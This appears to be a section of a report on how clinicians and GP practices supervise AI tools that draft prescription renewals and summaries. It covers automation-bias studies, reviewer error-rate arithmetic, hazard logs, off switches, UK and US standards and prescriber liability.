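Every gate and sample described so far depends on reviewers noticing the AI's errors, but reviewers miss some and introduce others. Guidance often calls for clinician review without saying how good it has to be. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, for example, asks for human oversight of all AI-informed decisions but doesn't say what share of errors the overseers should catch.

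### The error rate after review

Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The share of outputs that are wrong after review is:

R = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 renewals, with e = 4%, d = 60% and f = 1%. The reviewer catches 24 of the 40 errors and misses 16. She also wrongly changes about 10 of the 960 correct drafts, perhaps by stopping a drug that the patient needs. About 26 renewals, or 2.6%, are still wrong after her review, so the total fell by only about a third even though she caught 60% of the AI's errors.

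If she has to hurry, she may catch fewer.

| Share of errors caught (d) | Errors missed per 1,000 | Correct drafts wrongly changed | Wrong after review (R) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 16 | 10 | 2.6% |
| 40% | 24 | 10 | 3.4% |
| 24% | 30 | 10 | 4.0% |
| 10% | 36 | 10 | 4.6% |

At 24%, she adds as many errors as she removes. This break-even point is d = f(1 − e)/e, and below it the clinic would have fewer wrong renewals without her review.

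The formula counts all errors equally, but some are far more dangerous than others, so a clinic should record missed errors and wrong changes separately.

Time pressure may also do damage that d doesn't capture. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned a correct estimate for wrong AI guidance about 7% of the time. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. A hurried prescriber might likewise accept wrong doses no more often, but accept doses that are further from the right one. This is a guess, since the experiment covered a single task in one specialty.

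### Wrong advice in prescribing experiments

The most direct evidence about prescribing comes from an old study, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), which gave 120 senior medical students nine invented cases in a simulated prescribing system. Each case included one medicine that was clearly unsafe for the patient. In some cases the software gave a correct warning, in some it was switched off, and in others it failed to warn about the unsafe medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

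Students missed the unsafe medicine in 49% of cases with no software, 8% with a correct warning, and 78% when the software was on but failed to warn them. Without a warning, their own detection rate fell from about 51% to 22% when the software was on, because they expected it to do the checking. In the 1,000 renewals above, a detection rate (d) of 22% would make review slightly worse than no review.

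Students often followed false alarms too, withholding the safe medicine in 64% of those cases, compared with 7% when the software was off. Overall, correct advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and wrong advice raised them by 86.6%. The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

Students in a simulation may be more trusting than experienced prescribers with real patients, but doctors make similar mistakes. *Black Box Warning* describes an older study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

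### Doctors and flawed language models

A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether physicians could resist bad advice from a language model (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

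That average includes three cases in which the advice was sound, so the loss in the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. The training clearly did not fully protect them from bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than receiving bad advice.

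*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to fill in the whole formula. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from an AI system named CORA, with its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

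It would be easy to take 64.6% as d, but it leaves out the cases in which the physician had been wrong as well. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions and that physicians ended up with the right answer in only 31 of those 92. That makes d about 34%. They also ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right, so f was about 10%. The formula then gives:

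R = 0.125 × 0.66 + 0.875 × 0.10 ≈ 17%

CORA's own error rate was 12.5%. The physicians did much better with the AI than without it, but worse than if they had accepted all its answers. Most of this shortfall came from physicians who kept their own wrong answers.

The same counts may explain why d was so low. Physicians were initially wrong in 48% of the decisions CORA got wrong, but in only 27% of those it got right. CORA was more likely to be wrong on questions that physicians also found hard, where their review was least likely to help.

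*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a larger randomised study, asked 101 American generalists to write plans for cases that doctors had sent to specialists. Access to AI improved the plans, but these physicians, too, often left out appropriate recommendations that the AI had given them, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. More than 80% of the severe errors that AI systems made on their own were omissions, which a reviewer can easily miss.

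### When doctors improve on bad advice

Other studies are more encouraging about review. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Those who saw a single AI recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the AI, they would have chosen it in 31.8%.

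They often did this by moving to a treatment close to the recommended one. A few said the AI had made them think harder about the patient. Such adjustment is easier with a fluid volume or a dose than with a diagnosis, which may partly explain why these physicians coped better than those in Pakistan.

The result is weaker than it looks because physicians without advice chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference between that and 56.3% could be due to chance. Physicians also chose the AI's exact plan more often after seeing it, whether the plan was good or poor.

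*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a large language model. The cardiologists found clinically significant invented statements in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They usually caught these statements, and they made fewer errors with AMIE than without it. The 6.5% figure comes from their own reports, so it may not include inventions they missed.

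### Overridden alerts

Clinicians also ignore software that is right. Lyell's students overrode correct warnings in 8.3% of cases, a low rate, probably because every correct warning in the experiment concerned a serious danger. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In the later Nairobi trial, clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of visits with red alerts.

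A high override rate is not necessarily bad. If 90% of alerts are irrelevant, a careful doctor will override about 90% of them. The danger is that she will stop reading alerts and override the important ones too. In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, prescribers complained that excessive alerts distracted them, and the study notes that there is little good evidence on the best number of alerts.

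Ignoring alerts and automation bias can both come from the habit of acting on a tool's record instead of examining the patient. After seeing hundreds of useless alerts, or hundreds of sound drafts, a doctor expects the next one to be the same.

Some students said they had overridden a correct warning because the patient regularly took the drug. This matters for renewals because every patient who asks for one already takes the drug.

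### Why review weakens as the tool improves

If the AI is wrong 4% of the time, a clinician who reviews 50 renewals a day receives about two drafts with errors. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, she receives about one every 20 working days. At that lower rate, she has little reason to expect a mistake in any particular draft and little practice at finding one. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which highly accurate automation made people more likely to miss its failures.

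Clinicians can trust an AI too much after a short run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The study had no group that saw early mistakes, so it can't show how much the first ten suggestions contributed to these drops.

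Under this formula, review can also increase the number of wrong renewals if the AI becomes accurate enough. Suppose the AI improves until it is wrong in 50 of 10,000 renewals, while d stays at 60% and f at 1%. The reviewer catches 30 errors but wrongly changes about 100 correct renewals, so wrong renewals rise from 50 to about 120. Review is still worthwhile if an average AI error does more than about three times as much harm as an average wrong change. That may well be true for blood thinners, but it is less likely for acne gels.

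Reviewers do not always defer to accurate tools. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. But pathologists in a trial know they are being studied, and an error rate of 2.3% is still high for routine prescription renewals.

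### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI for years may also become worse at the work they are supposed to check. Researchers at four Polish endoscopy centres reported evidence of this in 2025. Before the centres adopted AI, doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in about 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

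There seems to be no comparable study of prescribers. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may fail to develop their own reasoning if they rely on language models for answers, but many of the warnings it cites come from opinion papers and surveys. The concern is still plausible. A young doctor who has only approved AI drafts may never learn to notice that a 78-year-old's recorded weight is too out of date to use in estimating kidney function.

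A clinic could watch for loss of skill among clinicians by asking them to handle a small share of prescription renewals without AI and comparing their error rates from year to year. Doing these renewals would also keep them in practice, though nobody has shown how much practice is enough.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a clinician writes down her decision before seeing the AI's, the AI can't influence her first judgement. But the evidence on whether this improves care is mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies with opposite results. In one, physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own decision. In the other, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first, because those who had already decided rarely changed their minds.

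Newer studies have found little difference between using AI from the start and using it only after making an initial decision. In the randomised trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who used AI as a first opinion scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those without it, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.22). *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found comparable accuracy when specialists used AI throughout and when they decided first.

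These studies mostly measured average accuracy, so deciding first could still help when the AI is wrong and hurt when it is right. Even when the AI is wrong, deciding first does not fully protect against its errors. The dermatology physicians always answered first, but they gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions in which only CORA was wrong.

Clinicians who decide before reading the AI's draft also lose most of the time it would have saved them. A clinic might therefore require them to decide first only for high-risk drugs and a random sample of other renewals.

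In another version, the AI checks the clinician's decision and alerts them only when its assessment differs. Kim and colleagues tested this with 50 pharmacists who checked whether pills matched a prescription. The pharmacists' trust fell most sharply when the AI wrongly flagged pills they had correctly accepted. The reported results concern trust, not accuracy, but people could easily come to ignore a tool that often raises false alarms, as they do other alerts.

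### Planting known errors

Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. A clinic could do the same with prescriptions:

1. A pharmacist writes realistic wrong drafts for invented patients, such as a full dose of rivaroxaban for someone with poor kidney function.
2. The software mixes them into the reviewer's ordinary queue.
3. Once the reviewer has decided, the software withdraws the draft so that it cannot reach a pharmacy.
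4. The clinic tells the reviewer about the test and records whether she caught the error.

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure d when real errors are rare. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, a clinic would need about 50,000 renewals to see 50 real errors, but it could plant 50 within a few months. If reviewers caught 30 of them, d would probably lie between 46% and 72%. The clinic should also mix in correct drafts for invented patients to measure f.

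Researchers have planted errors in experiments, including the trial in Pakistan, but there seems to be no published trial of this in live prescribing. The results could also overstate how well reviewers catch real errors, because reviewers who know about the tests may be more alert and invented errors may be easier to spot. Planting errors may not make reviewers better either. Lyell and colleagues note that exposing people to automation failures, training them or prompting them to verify had done little to reduce automation bias.

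### Protected time and the source data

No trial in this literature seems to have tested whether protected time for review improves prescribing. The case for it rests on common sense and on experiments such as Rosbach's. Making clinicians legally responsible for a prescription doesn't give them more time to review it. If each review takes three minutes, 50 renewals take two and a half hours, and a clinic that allows one hour can't expect the same depth of review.

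Showing clinicians the source data is better supported by evidence, but some of the findings are worrying. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, which is a good reason to make the source data easy to check. It also warns that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

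Chanda and colleagues found a large effect of this kind. When CORA was wrong and physicians thought none of its sources supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%). When they thought a source did support it, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously.

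CORA's sources were guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Someone reviewing a renewal also needs the patient's own data. For the woman on rivaroxaban, a guideline that supports 20 mg at her calculated kidney function would make the wrong dose look better justified. Showing "72 kg" beside the date it was measured would give the reviewer a chance to question the weight.

Software can also highlight which recommendations need closer checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians trained in AI. They received recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, produced by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points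 higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two additions. In a clinic where errors are rare, reviewers might also stop reading recommendations marked green.

### Two independent reviewers

Utah requires two physicians to approve prescriptions in the first stage of Nolla's acne pilot. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of errors, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the share of errors caught (d) rises to 84%. But if either reviewer can change a draft, the share of correct drafts made wrong (f) also rises, from 1% to about 2%. With an AI error rate of 4%, the error rate after review (R) is about 2.6%, the same as with one reviewer.

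Per 1,000 renewals, two reviewers miss about 6 errors instead of the 16 missed by one, but they wrongly change about 19 correct drafts instead of 10. This is a good trade-off for dangerous drugs. A third clinician who settles disagreements could prevent many of the wrong changes, but this would take more time.

Two reviewers rarely make errors independently. If the patient's weight in the record is out of date, both will see the same wrong number. Suppose 20% of errors are impossible to detect from the screen, and each reviewer independently catches 75% of the rest. Each catches 60% of all errors, but together they catch 75%, rather than the 84% expected if all their misses were independent. If the second reviewer can see the first one's approval, the second review may add even less.

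None of the studies above tested having two clinicians independently review an AI's prescriptions. The nearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who had AI models review each other's advice. Teams that combined models from different companies did better than a single company's models reviewing their own work, probably because their errors overlapped less. But adding a reviewer did not always help, and the gains depended on the final reviewer being a strong model.

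## Supervision inside a practice

How well a clinician can review an AI's drafts depends on what the practice has already decided, such as how much time to give her, what to show on her screen and whether to let her stop the tool. In England, two clinical safety standards cover much of this work. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to organisations that use it, including GP practices.

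### An inventory of functions

The practice should begin by listing every AI function it uses, rather than every product, because a single record system might summarise letters, draft renewals and flag overdue blood tests. Each entry should give the function's version, the data it reads, what it can change in the record, and who receives its output.

The list will go out of date unless someone maintains it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that generative products may gain new functions unintentionally or through a user's instructions. For example, a doctor might type "suggest a treatment" into a box meant for changing the style of a letter. The practice can ask suppliers for notice of updates and check the list each month against what staff see on their screens.

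Staff also bring in tools of their own. A survey reported in RCGP's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) found that 28% of British GPs used AI at work, and that some had obtained the tools themselves. Staff are more likely to admit using their own tools if the first question about it doesn't sound like an accusation.

### Someone who can switch it off

DCB0160 requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior, professionally registered clinician trained in digital safety. This officer judges whether the practice has controlled the risks, according to *GP mythbuster 109*, guidance from the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England. A practice without the expertise can seek help from its local NHS commissioner, its network of neighbouring practices or a private provider.

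A practice can get expertise from outside, but a named clinician on site, with a deputy, should be able to switch a tool off without the supplier's agreement or a partners' meeting. The practice should also test switching the tool off on a quiet afternoon, to learn what happens to half-finished drafts and who handles the requests instead. If nobody can handle them, staff will be reluctant to switch the tool off when they need to.

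### Permitted uses and the hazard log

The rules for each function can fit on a page. They might allow a renewal assistant to draft renewals of statins and blood pressure tablets for adults, but not to change a dose, draft anything for a pregnant patient, or renew a drug when a monitoring test is overdue. One community health centre's rules, in the Indian Health Service's *Operationalizing AI in Community Health Centers*, also bar staff from putting patient information into consumer AI products.

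A hazard log records what could go wrong, how badly, and what prevents it. These entries would suit a practice with a renewal assistant, a document summariser and a pattern detector.

| What could go wrong | Possible harm | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant calculates kidney function from an old weight | Overdose of a blood thinner, possibly fatal | The software blocks the draft if the weight is over a year old |
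| A summary adds a disease the patient does not have | Wrong treatment, needless tests | A clinician confirms each new long-term diagnosis against the original letter |
| A flag goes to someone on leave | Late diagnosis | A deputy sees every flag still unopened after two days |
| An update adds treatment advice | Staff follow untested advice | New functions stay off until the safety lead approves them |

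"A doctor reviews the output" should rarely be the only entry in the last column, because reviewers miss many errors. Blocking prescriptions based on an out-of-date patient weight, for example, works even when the doctor is tired.

*The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) cites medical-code mapping errors in QRisk2, a conventional software tool for calculating heart risk, that affected 270,000 people. A single practice would probably not have found these errors by reviewing its own patients one at a time, so a log also needs entries for faults that only the supplier can detect.

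### Staff, patients and incidents

Training should include examples of the tool's mistakes. A new doctor will probably learn more from ten minutes with three wrong draft prescriptions, including one based on an out-of-date patient weight, than from a general talk about AI. The practice has to repeat the training when people join or the tool changes.

English practices don't need a patient's explicit consent to use an AI scribe in that patient's own care, but they must tell patients about it and let them object (Digital Health, *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*, 2026). Telling patients also makes care safer. In August 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England warned that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, and that patients were often the ones who noticed (The Next Web, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*).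 One scribe had replaced a drug with another that had a similar name. A notice about a renewal assistant could therefore ask patients to compare the new label with their last box and phone if anything differs.

Someone should also check a sample of outputs against the full record. NHS England's scribe guidance tells organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, 2025 American guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, recommends checking tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than those that only help with paperwork.

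Staff should report an error even if they caught it in time. *Embedding AI Error Detection Into Primary Care Safety Culture* (2025) argues that practices should treat invented output as a safety error, not a technical glitch, and classify and investigate it as they would a human mistake. CQC inspectors look for reports to the software's developer and to the Yellow Card scheme, which the medicines regulator uses to collect reports of faulty devices. They also expect practices to share lessons with other parts of the NHS.

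### Which rules are binding

NHS England calls the English standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 "mandatory" in the overview of its current review. But according to the supporting information for the *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must only "have regard to" them. In law, this usually means that an organisation must consider a standard seriously and have a good reason to depart from it. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, in force from July 2025, and in February 2026 made it possible for the duty to cover IT suppliers. Neither change applies to the current versions, which date from 2018, but NHS England expects future versions to use the new powers.

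In practice, a GP would be unwise to treat the standards as optional. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, from the NHS's AI and Digital Regulations Service, tells organisations not to adopt technology that does not meet the standards, and CQC inspectors ask to see the hazard log.

| Source | Who it is for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 | Makers of health software | Health bodies must have regard to it |
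| DCB0160 | Organisations that use health software | Health bodies must have regard to it |
| NHS England's scribe guidance | Organisations in England adopting scribes | Advice, but parts of it restate binding data protection and device law |
| CQC's guidance | GP practices in England | Not law, but inspectors follow it |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | American healthcare organisations | Voluntary |
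| RCGP's recommendations | Governments, commissioners, suppliers and GPs | Advice |

The American guidance is not binding, as National Law Review notes, although the privacy law it refers to is. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, wrote it with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. CHAI (2026) added governance playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification about a week later. The certification covers an organisation's governance and does not validate individual tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *AI Governance in Health Care*, suggests that organisations without a comparable framework may face more scrutiny as these norms spread.

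DCB0160 is more useful before launch, because it requires a risk assessment of the particular software in the particular organisation. The American guidance is more useful afterwards. It recommends that the supplier report model changes through an agreed channel, so that the organisation can run an extra performance check. It also recommends reporting incidents confidentially to an independent body that can find patterns across many organisations. The 11 focus groups that NHS England held on its own standards identified monitoring after launch as a weakness, along with AI governance and compliance tracking.

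Practices' own checks became more important in July 2026. Until then, NHS England had treated a scribe that summarised with generative AI as a likely medical device. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) announced new guidance from Britain's device regulator. The guidance confirms that some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices, although products that support diagnosis or treatment still are. A practice using an exempt scribe may be the only organisation checking how well the scribe works with real patients.

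### The London patient who did not have diabetes

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening in London, although he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025) reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that the man's GP record contained a summary generated by Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis around that time, but the summary described chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and listed drugs and doses he was not taking. It gave the hospital as "Health Hospital", on Care Road in "Health City".

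An NHS representative told Nolan that the member of staff checking the summary at the practice started to correct the mistake, was distracted, and accidentally saved the original version. More training in spotting AI errors would not have helped, because the reviewer had already found the mistake.

The failure came when the reviewer saved the summary, so the best control would have been at that step. The software could have discarded the AI's version as soon as someone edited it, or refused to file a new long-term diagnosis until the reviewer confirmed it against the hospital's letter. A practice can't redesign its supplier's software, but a good hazard log would have included the risk of staff filing the uncorrected draft, and the safety officer could have asked the supplier what prevented it. If nothing did, the practice could have stopped using the tool to add diagnoses.

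Simple rules might have caught the error too. Doctors normally diagnose type 2 diabetes with a blood test, so software could hold any new diabetes entry without a supporting test result. It could also compare the hospital's name with a list of real hospitals.

A random audit of 10% of summaries would probably have missed his. A weekly list of every new diagnosis of diabetes or heart disease taken from an AI summary would have included him, and would be short in most practices. Incident reporting could also have caught the error. Turning tonsillitis into angina is a serious fault even if someone corrects it, and a report that day would have given the safety officer a reason to reopen the record and find the wrong version.

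A nurse eventually questioned the diagnosis at a blood test the man had already booked, and the two of them looked through his notes. The practice was lucky, because another patient might have attended the screening without asking why. A renewal assistant or pattern detector would have treated the false diabetes diagnosis and drug list as facts.

The NHS representative called the incident a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are fairly inevitable when an AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. The employee's view is more useful to a practice, because people who process documents all day will sometimes be distracted, and a hazard log is meant to help the practice plan for that.

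### Six doctors and two new tools

Suppose an English practice has six doctors, a pharmacist and 10,000 patients. A supplier offers it an assistant that drafts prescription renewals and a detector that flags falling kidney function. The practice limits the assistant to statins and blood pressure tablets, which account for 200 requests a week. The detector raises 11 flags a week, and about one in seven is correct. A real practice could replace these invented figures with its own.

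| Days | Renewal assistant | Pattern detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | Off. The practice names a safety lead and deputy, writes the rules and hazard log, checks the supplier's safety documents and tests the off switch | Off, with the same preparation |
| 15–42 | Silent. The pharmacist compares 50 hidden drafts a week with the full record | Silent. The pharmacist checks ten flagged and five unflagged patients a week |
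| 43–63 | Two doctors see the drafts and approve or change each one | Still silent |
| 64–84 | All six doctors use it | Live. The pharmacist receives the flags |
| 85–90 | The partners keep it, narrow it or stop it | The partners keep it, raise its threshold or stop it |

The safety lead and practice manager might need 20 hours between them to prepare. During the silent month, the pharmacist needs about five and a half hours a week for checks, at five minutes each. If she finds a patient in immediate danger, she phones the duty doctor even though the tool is silent.

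The tools go live three weeks apart to give staff time to adjust and the practice a better chance of telling which tool caused a new problem. Even if the pharmacist finds no serious errors in any of the 200 comparisons, the assistant could still make them in up to 1.5% of drafts, so the doctors continue to approve every renewal after day 90.

Once both tools are running, supervision takes nearly seven hours a week.

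| Weekly task | Assistant | Detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Check 20 approved drafts against the full record | 1 h 40 min | – |
| Follow up 11 flags | – | 2 h 45 min |
| Read five unflagged charts | – | 25 min |
| Review incidents, updates and the hazard log | 30 min | 30 min |
| Staff meetings, averaged over the month | 30 min | 30 min |
| Total | 2 h 40 min | 4 h 10 min |

Whether the assistant is worth the supervision it needs depends on how quickly the doctors already work. If a renewal takes four minutes without the assistant and three with it, the doctors save three hours and 20 minutes a week, but supervision takes up all but 40 minutes of that. The practice could save far more time by letting doctors approve each draft in one minute, but such quick approvals are the most likely way for the arrangement to become unsafe. The partners should therefore check how long reviews take as well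 as how many errors the audit finds.

The detector saves no time, but it finds one or two patients a week whose kidney function really is declining. Finding each one takes under three hours of staff time, which seems reasonable if their doctors would not have noticed the decline and can act on it.

The practice also decides in advance when to stop. Any member of staff can have a tool switched off at once if:

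- it mixes up two patients or drafts a forbidden drug
- a patient comes to serious harm and the tool may have contributed
- a new function appears, or the supplier changes the model without notice
- laboratory results stop arriving or arrive in a different unit.

The safety lead pauses the assistant if a month's audit of 80 approved drafts finds two serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were 0.2%, this would happen in about one month in 90. She pauses the detector if 20 flags are past their five-day deadline, because a flag that nobody reads may give the practice false confidence. Both tools stay off when she and her deputy are both away. Before restarting a tool after an error, she records the cause and the fix, and the pharmacist checks another 50 hidden outputs.

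The schedule would also fit within NHS England's four-month limit for AI scribe pilots. Those pilots must still follow the ordinary rules, and it would be sensible to hold a renewal assistant to them too.

### Can a small practice do this?

Seven hours is most of a working day, and many practices don't have a pharmacist. Slides that CHAI presented to CHCANYS, New York's association of community health centres, in July 2026 list other obstacles, including stretched compliance teams, high staff turnover and little power to negotiate with suppliers. The American certification is for hospitals and health systems, and the first organisation to earn it was Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large New Jersey network. In England, SSLMCs, which represents GPs in Surrey and Sussex, advises that a trained clinical safety officer should oversee each deployment. A doctor in a two-partner practice could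 reasonably call this impossible.

Neighbouring practices can share much of the preparation. If 15 of the 20 hours go on work that is the same everywhere, such as reading the supplier's safety documents and listing common hazards, one safety officer could do that part for ten practices. This would reduce their combined time from 200 hours to 65. RCGP wants commissioners to provide safety experts and central procurement for this reason. NHS England has promised example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes during 2026 and 2027, although many practices will have bought a scribe before these documents arrive.

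More ambitiously, Scott and colleagues propose that large health services set up clinical AI units to validate and pilot tools for smaller services. Such a unit could run one silent test on 100,000 patients instead of ten small ones, and could employ someone who understands the statistics. It would also have more influence over a supplier that refused to give notice of updates. Outside evaluators, like those Utah has recruited, could do similar work and would be more credible than the company selling the tool, provided the company doesn't choose or pay them.

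Central testing can still miss local faults. A tool that worked well in the test may fail at a practice whose laboratory reports creatinine in a different unit, so Scott and colleagues want local validation even for tools with regulatory approval. A shared hazard log can also make people careless. Ten practices that copy it without reading it will all miss any hazard its author missed.

Sharing does much less to reduce the weekly work. Someone at the practice still has to phone patients with falling kidney function, train new receptionists and switch the tool off when needed. A shared officer who reads update notes and reviews incidents for all ten practices might save each practice one of its seven hours a week. A network pharmacist could handle the tool's flags, but only if someone pays for her time and she can see each practice's records.

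There seems to be no study of whether practices that follow DCB0160 harm fewer patients than those that don't, so some of the paperwork may turn out to be useless. The case for following up flags and keeping a working off switch is much stronger. A practice that can't do both should leave the tools off, even if the supplier offers them free. This could keep the tools from patients in the understaffed areas that might benefit most, so commissioners who want them used there should pay for staff time as well as the software.

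## What stays the prescriber's responsibility, and who is liable

A practice can divide the work of supervising an AI tool among its staff, but each prescription still carries one prescriber's name. Most of that prescriber's duties predate AI and don't depend on who or what wrote the draft.

### What a signature carries

The General Medical Council, which registers Britain's doctors, sets out the prescriber's main duty in *Good medical practice*, in force since January 2024. Doctors may prescribe, including repeat prescriptions, only when they know enough about the patient's health and are satisfied that the drug will meet the patient's needs. The council's separate guidance on prescribing makes doctors responsible for every prescription they sign. It also says that patients on repeat medicines should be monitored and that only competent staff should prepare repeat prescriptions. British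 GPs have long been responsible for receptionists' mistakes in the repeat prescriptions they sign, and the same presumably applies to an AI's mistakes.

Before renewing the 78-year-old woman's rivaroxaban, her doctor should know her current weight and kidney function and whether she takes ibuprofen. The doctor then has to judge whether 20 mg is still the right dose, arrange the next blood test, make sure the patient understands the risk of bleeding and still wants the drug, and record enough for a colleague to follow the reasoning. Software can find the weight, book the test and write the note, but the doctor still has to decide whether all this is good enough to justify the prescription.

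Doctors don't always meet this standard. *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* covers 12 doctors at a Finnish health centre, who described renewal as both a treatment decision and a technical task. It became more of a technical task when they had many requests and little time. They found it easier to renew drugs for patients they knew, and gave those patients longer renewals.

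In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the state boards that license doctors, issued guidance on AI in April 2024. Under the guidance, the physician is ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any harm, and accepting an AI's output without applying any judgment is a breach of professional duty. This is advice to those boards, not law. Doctronic's proposal to Utah, which is part of the company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, cites the guidance's call to collaborate on AI. Doctronic argues in the proposal that limited refills are low-risk and deserve lighter scrutiny. That may be right, but the guidance gives little support to a renewal that no physician has judged.

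The American Medical Association, the largest American doctors' group, has warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes", ABC News reported.

Utah's agreement relaxes some of these duties. A telehealth provider must normally create and keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to her, but Doctronic's AI does not have to do either. The company promises to log every decision the AI makes, which would help an investigator, but a log on the company's servers does little for the patient's next doctor.

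The patient's consent also covers less than it appears to. Before discussing a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain, and she must acknowledge this before continuing. These disclosures cover the use of AI, but consent to treatment also depends on medical facts, such as whether anyone has tested her kidney function this year.

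### When a pattern detector raises a flag

No medical regulator seems to have set a deadline for reading an AI's flag, so the best guide is how the law treats test results. A doctor who orders a blood test has to make sure someone reads the result and acts on it. Nobody orders a flag for a particular patient, but a practice that turns on a detector has chosen to receive its flags, and patients and colleagues may reasonably assume somebody reads them.

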